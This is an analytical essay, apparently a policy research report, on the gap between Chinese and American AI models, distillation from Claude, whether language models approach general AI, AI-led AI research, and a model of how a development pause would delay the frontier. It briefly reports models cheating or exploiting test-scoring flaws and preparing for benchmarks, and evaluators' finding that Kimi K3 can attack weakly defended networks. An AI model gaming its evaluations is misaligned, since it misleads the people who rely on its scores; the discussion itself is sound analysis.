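| Open-weight models, narrow cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark |
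| Open-weight models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

The last row matters most for monitoring the use of dangerous models, because it implies that a frontier capability can run on a home computer within about a year. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is much too large to run on one.

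### Why measured leads can mislead

CAISI and Epoch AI studied open-weight models in the same spring, but one estimated twice as long a delay as the other. This is partly because converting scores to months is imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of 8 points on its index, which it counts as a delay of four months. But it also compares this gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

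These measurements also show only how long ago closed models reached open-weight models' current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scores 51. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open-weight models would take to reach 60. If the leading models have just made a large advance, the measured lag won't reflect it until open-weight models catch up.

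A shorter delay may not mean a smaller difference in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, argues that progress has sped up so much that the delay UK AISI put at four to seven months in 2026 represents about as much progress as the delay it put at six to ten months in 2025.

The real gap may exceed four months because the leading companies keep advanced models unpublished, which leaves them out of the comparison, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's estimate. The public gap is the relevant one for ordinary users, but the unpublished models also matter for a slowdown because a leader can use them in its own research.

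Developers can also prepare a model for the tests by training it heavily on similar tasks, so they rarely need to cheat by training it on the answers. The model may then do worse on unfamiliar work than its scores suggest. Lambert thinks such preparation makes Chinese companies, which need good scores to get noticed, appear somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

Observers disagreed, for example, about whether Kimi K3 had caught up with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. K3 ranked first there for building the visible part of websites, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple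 of weeks*. But Moonshot itself acknowledged that K3 trailed both American models overall.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government evaluators a week after the launch, reports on K3's hacking ability. One test gives a model known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and checks how far it gets towards exploiting them. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 on average.

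In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Although K3 is well behind the frontier, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the evaluators judged that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in.

Overall, Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which he cites, also suggested six months and put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies are keeping pace, but not that they are about to overtake.

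### How much followers take from the leaders

The compute needed to match a given capability falls too slowly to explain delays this short. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index with an estimated eleventh of the compute. If the compute needed fell fourfold each year, it would only have halved in that time. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and K2.5's score may overstate its capabilities. Even so, Moonshot probably either had unusually good methods or got a lot of help from stronger models.

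American companies and officials say Chinese developers had help from American models. Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

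Lambert's reply is the most useful because he trains models with the same technique. He thought DeepSeek's share, only 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the other two companies had taken enough to matter. He estimated their total at 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with the 20 billion his own team had used at a similar stage of training. But he doubted that distillation was crucial. Training a model on another model's answers is a research problem in itself, and can make the model worse. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning from their own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace.

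The amounts have since grown. Anthropic's September report attributes these numbers of exchanges to each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

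Lambert assumed that the earlier exchanges were 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek is no longer a minor case either. But the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much training data the companies gained. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured from Claude. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research, so followers depend on the leaders' models for help with research as well as for answers to train on.

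Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but three American security agencies have made similar accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a joint advisory from September 2026 that called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how six Chinese companies build models. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale of the effort. That inference is weak, because the number of exchanges reflects how much the companies wanted the data but doesn't measure how much they gained from it.

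### Where Kimi K3's ability came from

Moonshot's K3 is the most disputed case. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3 and joked about a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

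The joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months. But Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 in the last stages of post-training, particularly as Axios dates Fable's release to June. The joke also doesn't address distillation from older models, and Anthropic's September report mainly describes Moonshot drawing on Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models. There is therefore better evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude models than that it built K3 from Fable 5.

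Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, tried to put numbers on K3's sources. His rough guess, which Mowshowitz reproduces, covers only the part of K3's test results that looked surprisingly high:

| Source of the unexpected gain | Share |
|---|---|
| Preparing for the tests | 25% |
| Training on common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in how tests are scored | 20% |
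| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New methods that Western leaders did not already have | 10% |
| Real improvement on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech's percentages are his own guesses from the days after the launch. They explain only why K3 exceeded expectations, so distillation could account for more or less than 15% of the rest of its ability. The first three rows add up to 65%, so on his view most of the surprise came from tests overstating what K3 could do.

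Other observations support a middle position. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has no obvious reason to flatter a rival, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. K3 was the largest open-weight model to date, which explains part of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, based on how well it did mathematics without writing out any steps. Mowshowitz thinks its post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. If both are right, access to Claude shortened Moonshot's delay by a month or two, but Moonshot did not need it to be able to build such a model.

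### What Chinese companies have invented

Moonshot's published work suggests that it can do its own research. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced MuonClip, a version of the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Very large training runs sometimes become unstable, and a sudden jump in errors can waste expensive compute. The team reports training K2 with MuonClip on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jump.

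Moonshot also developed Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Moonshot's method keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, but the summary cannot keep every earlier token separate. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot tested the idea on a much smaller model in October 2025 before using a modified version in K3.

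Both inventions save compute, as one would expect from companies that have less of it. They also help the leaders, who can read the papers and apply the same savings to larger budgets. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, says that several techniques from Chinese laboratories have become central to American models. According to Leech's list, however, the Western leaders already had most of K3's new components in some form.

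*America First* nevertheless says that Chinese progress probably depends on American progress, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. The evidence suggests that the strongest Chinese companies could build good models without distillation, but would take longer. It is much less clear that they could set the frontier, because nearly all their inventions so far have been cheaper ways to reach a level others had already shown to be possible.

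## Are current language models far from general AI?

Nearly everything that has spread from the leading developers so far is a language model, a system that learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. The spread of these models matters less if general AI needs something else, but if they are close to general AI, other developers already have most of what a slowdown is meant to hold back.

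### What counts as general AI

People disagree about how far current language models are from general AI partly because they define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that definition covers physical work such as plumbing.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI with a single well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points and is measured with tasks adapted from human tests, so a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

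| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029, but three of the ten scores did not change, so the average pace is a poor basis for a forecast.

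The total also depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually cannot function normally, and varies how much such gaps lower the total. A plain average of GPT-5's scores is 57%. Averaging their square roots and squaring the result gives 49%. A geometric mean, which multiplies all ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives zero because one score is zero.

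None of these numbers measures danger. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialised professional knowledge out of their score, and they warn that it does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that their definition excludes acting autonomously and does not settle whether an AI may rely on a person's prompts. The score does include keeping a musical beat, which an AI would not need to run a cyberattack or a research project.

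In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a model that does well at a task after training on millions of similar examples has shown skill but little intelligence.

Testers usually apply these definitions to one model at a time. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may instead arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. If so, tests of single models understate how close AGI is.

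### The case that language models are on the wrong path

In early 2025, most researchers doubted that language models would lead to AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now dated because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been out for only a few months. It is also unclear whether respondents would count the training methods of 2026 as scaled-up "current approaches" or as new ones.

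Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI can't learn enough from text alone. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that AI needs to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, by predicting how an abstract description of a scene will change. The byte comparison is not very persuasive by itself, since people born blind grow up intelligent without that visual data. But LeCun is right that a language model can describe how to load a dishwasher without being able to load one.

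Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples and that language models make things up because they have no stable picture of what is true. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects language models to level off and general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the brain learns. His main reason is the difference in how people and language models learn. People can enter an unfamiliar field, think about it for years and develop ideas nobody taught them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it works out during a task unless that fits into the text it can consult.

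The four critics agree less than people often assume. Evidence that models can solve new problems greatly weakens some of Marcus's and Chollet's claims, but has little bearing on LeCun's point about the physical world.

### New problems

Chollet built a test called ARC for his definition, using puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, and early language models did very badly. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more compute. Leading models scored only a few per cent on a harder second version in March 2025, but within a year the best scored above 80%.

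The third version, released in March 2026, uses small games that come without instructions, and the leading models of the time scored below 1%. This is good evidence that those models were poor at exploring an unfamiliar setting, but it does little to show that the limit is permanent, because scores on the first two versions also started near the bottom.

Mathematics has been a bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settles one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive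 of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

These results refute the claim that language models can only recombine answers they have already seen, at least in any sense that would be reassuring. A sceptic can still reply that mathematics suits language models unusually well. It is written in symbols, and a proof is either valid or not, so developers can reward correct answers automatically during training. They can't check a business plan or a choice of research topic in the same way. Chollet's criticism that the models learn inefficiently also still holds, because they needed vastly more practice than any human mathematician. But an AI that learns inefficiently can be dangerous if its developer can afford the compute.

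### Reliability on longer work

LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and cannot recover, it completes n steps correctly with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate per step gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. This calculation overstates the chance of failure when each step is a single word, because models now notice and correct many of their own mistakes. It is a better rough guide to long tasks, where some errors go uncorrected.

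METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Todd reports that most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April, and in October Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. By LeCun's formula, a model that completes six-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete a 40-hour task only 23% of the time. Errors therefore remain a problem on long tasks, but a shrinking one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven.

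Going from six hours to a working month of 167 hours takes just under five more doublings. Models would reach month-long tasks in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in the autumn of 2029 at the older pace of seven months. Both dates assume the trend continues and that skill at well-specified software tasks carries over to other work.

The second assumption is doubtful. Vals AI, a testing company, runs models on work in fields such as finance and software. Its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first in the index of 6 October 2026, with 68.9%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, the best model from a Chinese company in the top five, scored 55.2%. A worker who failed nearly a third of their assignments would soon lose their job, but a model that fails this often can still save time if someone can check its output quickly.

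The use of AI in the economy also lags behind its test results. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI assistance at the end of 2025, and he finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Some of this lag is because companies are slow to change their habits, so it is an imprecise measure of how capable the models are. But general AI had clearly not arrived by the autumn of 2026 under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most paid work.

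### Learning from experience

Byrnes's objection has held up best. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories, the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. They test, for example, whether an AI can recall a story after a delay, or remember a correction and apply it unprompted in later work, as a new employee does from the first week.

Developers can work around the problem by having an agent keep notes and read them before each task, or by training new models on what older ones learned. These substitutes are clumsy, since notes hold facts better than skills, and retraining takes time. An agent that finishes a task in a day may not need to remember last month, but one that is supposed to develop a research programme over several years probably does.

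Physical understanding is harder to judge, because solving equations about fluids is little evidence of being able to handle a glass of water. AI could satisfy a literal reading of OpenAI's charter only if robots could do manual work well. But most of the dangers that motivate a slowdown, such as cyberattacks and AI systems that build more capable successors, involve work on a computer, so the case for a slowdown would not be much weaker even if LeCun were entirely right about robots.

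### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, requires AI that is good at AI research, but not general AI in any of the senses above. If language models became good enough at AI research, they could help find the methods that sceptics say they lack.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure had been below 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company got there:

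1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI did.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each one on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

"Led" means AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

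Claude supplied the ratings, so errors in its judgement could affect the level, though they would probably affect the direction of change less. The share of work that Claude leads also differs from the gain in research speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed of research this way would require Claude to lead half the work. In practice, Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead, while supervising it takes time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's own view in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

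Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and judged that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes need repeated human guidance or contributions.

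Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the safety report unless he meant that AI now helps engineers design, train and debug new models, rather than that each improvement speeds up the next. Such help can shorten the time between releases without changing the overall rate of progress much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The safety report is the better evidence because it directly addresses the overall rate of research, and people tend to speak enthusiastically in interviews.

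Writing code is only part of research, and choosing the right experiment may matter more when compute is scarce. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A researcher who needs half as much experimental compute as another to reach the same score counts as twice as good.

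Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

However, the models' final scores continued to double about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be true because scores on a hard problem tend to flatten out as a researcher uses more compute, so a slightly better model can reach the experts' final score much earlier and still finish only a little above it. The faster trend matters more if compute is what limits AI research, but the slower one is more relevant if the aim is to find results that experts could not reach at all.

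TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether the model can decide what is worth studying. Anthropic's separate TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs, and a model's score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that even other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, so this kind of judgement is hard to measure. Models seem to be improving at smaller choices within a project. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

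The evidence suggests that AI runs experiments very well but has not yet been shown to choose research directions equally well. It is some distance from recursive self-improvement without people, but well beyond the ordinary software tools to which Byrnes has compared language-model assistants.

### Who has forecast this best

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AGI and argued in 2025 that it might well arrive by 2030, scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

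| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks completed with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
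| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers found wildly aggressive, has been fairly accurate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its speed, and in September Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company. Todd attributes his own errors partly to doubts in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. He also assumed that equal gains in benchmark scores took equal progress, but going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

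This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI will soon stall, but a weaker reason to expect general AI soon. Progress after 2024 stayed on the faster trend, which made nearly all the forecasts in the table too slow, so they are closer to one surprise than five. Most of them also concern tests and revenue, which developers work hard to raise. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Sceptics mainly argue that current models lack particular abilities, and forecasts of test scores are hardly relevant to that claim.

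### If general AI is far off

If Byrnes is right and language models level off before they become general, followers would have copied something useful and sometimes harmful, but not the technology that could threaten human control. It would be premature to claim that it is too late to slow development, because nobody could yet build that technology. Governments would have years to set up inspections and agree on rules.

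Those rules might never apply to a brain-like general AI, though. Most proposals limit compute, measured in chips or FLOP, and Byrnes expects such a system to need far less of it than frontier language models do. If so, once someone published the method, far more groups could afford to use it than can afford to train a frontier model today.

A limit on language models could even bring the other approach closer. In 2023, Byrnes leaned towards thinking that putting language models on hold would lead to more algorithmic progress overall, though without much confidence. Small groups could reach the cutting edge cheaply, and they would compete on better algorithms because they could no longer compete on size. Researchers who now spend their time on giant training runs might do something more original. But research assistants based on language models would be worse, AI companies would have less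 profit to reinvest, and some discoveries may only be possible with very large runs.

AI assistants were a minor convenience in 2023, but Claude now leads a quarter of the research at one of the main laboratories. Holding back better assistants would therefore slow every approach to AI that uses them, including brain-like ones. But if a pause left existing models in use, researchers with spare time could still use today's assistants. The overall effect of a pause probably depends on whether the rules cover AI research in general or only large language models.

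An early pause would also carry a political risk, as a halt over GPT-2 would have in 2019. If nothing alarming followed, people might resist the next request to pause. They might equally treat the first pause as practice and find a second agreement easier. Supporters could make resistance less likely by saying beforehand what the pause was for, such as a particular piece of safety research, so that an uneventful year would not seem wasted.

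### If it is near

If language models need only modest additions to become general, or to do most AI research themselves, rules to slow AI development could focus on large language models and the few companies that build the best ones.

The problem with negotiating a slowdown would be the time it takes. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, two years of negotiation would be enough for them to go from six-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than two months. Followers at their current distance would reach any given ability four to eight months after the leaders, unless the leaders' slowdown also held the followers back. If an agreement were signed after the first model could run a research laboratory, other developers might be less than a year from having such a model too. And if the leaders' models had sped up the leaders' own research by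 then, each month of delay in signing would allow more progress than the last.

Byrnes's view and the view that language models are close to general AI both include a period in which these models help with AI research, and in both the danger rises if that help becomes very good. A rule restricting how companies use their newest models for research would therefore be useful whichever view is right, while a cap on the size of training runs is useful mainly if scaling language models leads to general AI.

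## How much would progress slow if the leading developers stopped?

If the leading developers stopped, the delay would depend mainly on how far behind the nearest follower was and how fast it could progress with nobody ahead to copy. A simple model illustrates how these two factors combine. Its inputs are assumed, though published estimates exist for some of them.

Suppose the leaders pause for P months. A follower is L months behind and, without leaders to copy, moves at r times the frontier's normal pace. It needs L/r months to reach the leaders' level, and the frontier stands still until then. If the pause ends by that time, it delays the frontier by its full length, P. If the pause lasts longer, the follower pushes the frontier forward for the remaining P − L/r months and makes rP − L months of normal progress. The delay is then

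P − (rP − L) = P(1 − r) + L.

The developers who paused end up rP − L months behind. The formula also assumes that they can quickly adopt whatever the follower found during the pause.

| Who stops | Length of pause (P) | Follower's distance (L) | Follower's speed (r) | Delay to the frontier | Position of those who paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, with an equal rival close behind | 6 months | 2 months | 1 | 2 months | 4 months behind |
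| All American leaders | 12 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 12 months | Level |
| All American leaders | 24 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 18 months | 6 months behind |

### One company or all of them

A company that stops alone cannot delay the frontier much. If an equally fast rival is two months behind, the delay would be two months whether the company paused for six months or stopped permanently. The company itself would lose far more than the field would. The model may slightly understate the delay, because rivals learn from one another. If losing one company's ideas slowed everyone else to 0.9 times the normal pace, a six-month pause would delay the frontier by 2.6 months instead of two.

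A joint pause works better than a pause by one company because the nearest active developer is further behind and can no longer copy the companies it used to follow. A single holdout would undo most of the delay. If every American leader but one stopped for 12 months, and the holdout started two months behind and progressed at 0.8 times the normal pace, the delay would fall from 12 months to 4.4.

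The next table keeps the follower six months behind and varies its speed.

| Follower's speed without leaders (r) | Delay from a 6-month pause | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

People who disagree about how much followers depend on the leaders can still agree on how long a short joint pause would delay the frontier. A six-month pause would delay it by six months even if followers needed no help from the leaders. A two-year pause would delay it by between six and 24 months, depending on how much help followers need.

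### What the model leaves out

The model treats the follower's speed as fixed, but a pause could change it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate about pausing AI, quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who expects the researchers least concerned about safety to join companies in countries that have not paused. Some could do so remotely. She also expects governments in those countries to invest more in AI while they have a chance to get ahead. If these changes raised r from 0.5 to 0.75, the delay from a two-year pause would fall from 18 months to 12.

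Staff and money would probably move less during a short pause, since companies could keep selling existing models and paying researchers. Researchers who left would also need chips, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. In a two-year pause, though, many researchers would tire of waiting.

A pause also sends a political signal, because a company that gives up a lead worth billions of dollars is more believable when it warns of danger than one that keeps building. Other governments might respond with their own limits. The follower would then stop too, and the delay would last as long as both held back. But those governments might equally see a chance to overtake. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of this political effect, but it could be larger than the direct effect on research, especially if only one company pauses.

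A pause would leave existing models in use, so followers could still rent them to speed up their research or train on their outputs. This would help them much more in reaching the leaders' old level than in going beyond it, so their progress would slow once they caught up. If a follower caught up at 0.5 times the normal pace and continued at 0.25 times, a two-year pause would delay progress by 21 months instead of 18.

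The opposite could happen if AI began to do most of the research. A follower that reached that point during a pause would speed up, and the paused developers could fall behind much faster than the table suggests. The model is therefore least reliable for a long pause that starts just before AI does most AI research, which is when many supporters of a pause would most want one.

### How long China would need

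The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

In the catch-up model, these estimates imply that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of the normal frontier pace while catching up. The assumed value of 0.5 is in the middle of this range. A 12-month American pause would then delay progress by 12 months, and a 24-month pause would delay it by 16 to 20 months if Chinese developers kept the same speed after catching up. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives a slightly longer American lead of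 six to nine months. If China still needed a year to close that gap, its speed would be 0.5 to 0.75 of the normal pace.

The estimate of a year is a judgement by people who study AI forecasts, and there has been no halt to test it against. Chinese companies might do better than expected once they had to rely on their own research, as some of their inventions suggest, or they might do worse, since none of them has yet set the frontier.

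The AI Futures Project concludes that domestic pacing can delay progress by "at most a year or so". This is shorter than the 16 to 20 months above because the group is counting the time before China takes the lead. It expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A country willing to fall behind could delay the frontier for longer, but few supporters of an American pause recommend that.

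An extra year could still greatly lengthen the period that worries the group most. In one of its worked examples, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. An extra year would make that period two-thirds longer. The group would rather slow down later than earlier, because people would then have more capable models to study. But it also thinks early practice would help, because governments and companies would learn how to pace development and find it easier to do again.

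All these figures assume that followers have to catch up through their own work. If a follower stole the leaders' best model on the first day of a pause, it would catch up immediately. With r at 0.5, a 12-month pause would then delay the frontier by six months instead of 12. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state. It suggests that pacing capabilities while working quickly on security might give the United States a larger lead over China at the stage of superhuman AI than racing would.

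Leaders could also protect their lead by keeping new models to themselves. *America First* points out that companies could release models more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. Followers would then have less to copy, and American companies could keep their advantage without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation. Even if it is right, secrecy alone would slow the followers but not the frontier, which would slow only if the leaders also did less research.

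### A lead measured in compute

Forethought, a research group, gives a different reason why the United States could go slower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, concedes that the American lead in research is only a few months. But the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack thinks this multiyear lead in compute matters more.

Other estimates are similar. Wang puts the advantage at roughly seven times, and Astral Codex Ten's late 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten times and growing.

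A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but the gains diminish because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. These figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute. If so, a laboratory that used twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival would work about 1.4 times as fast.

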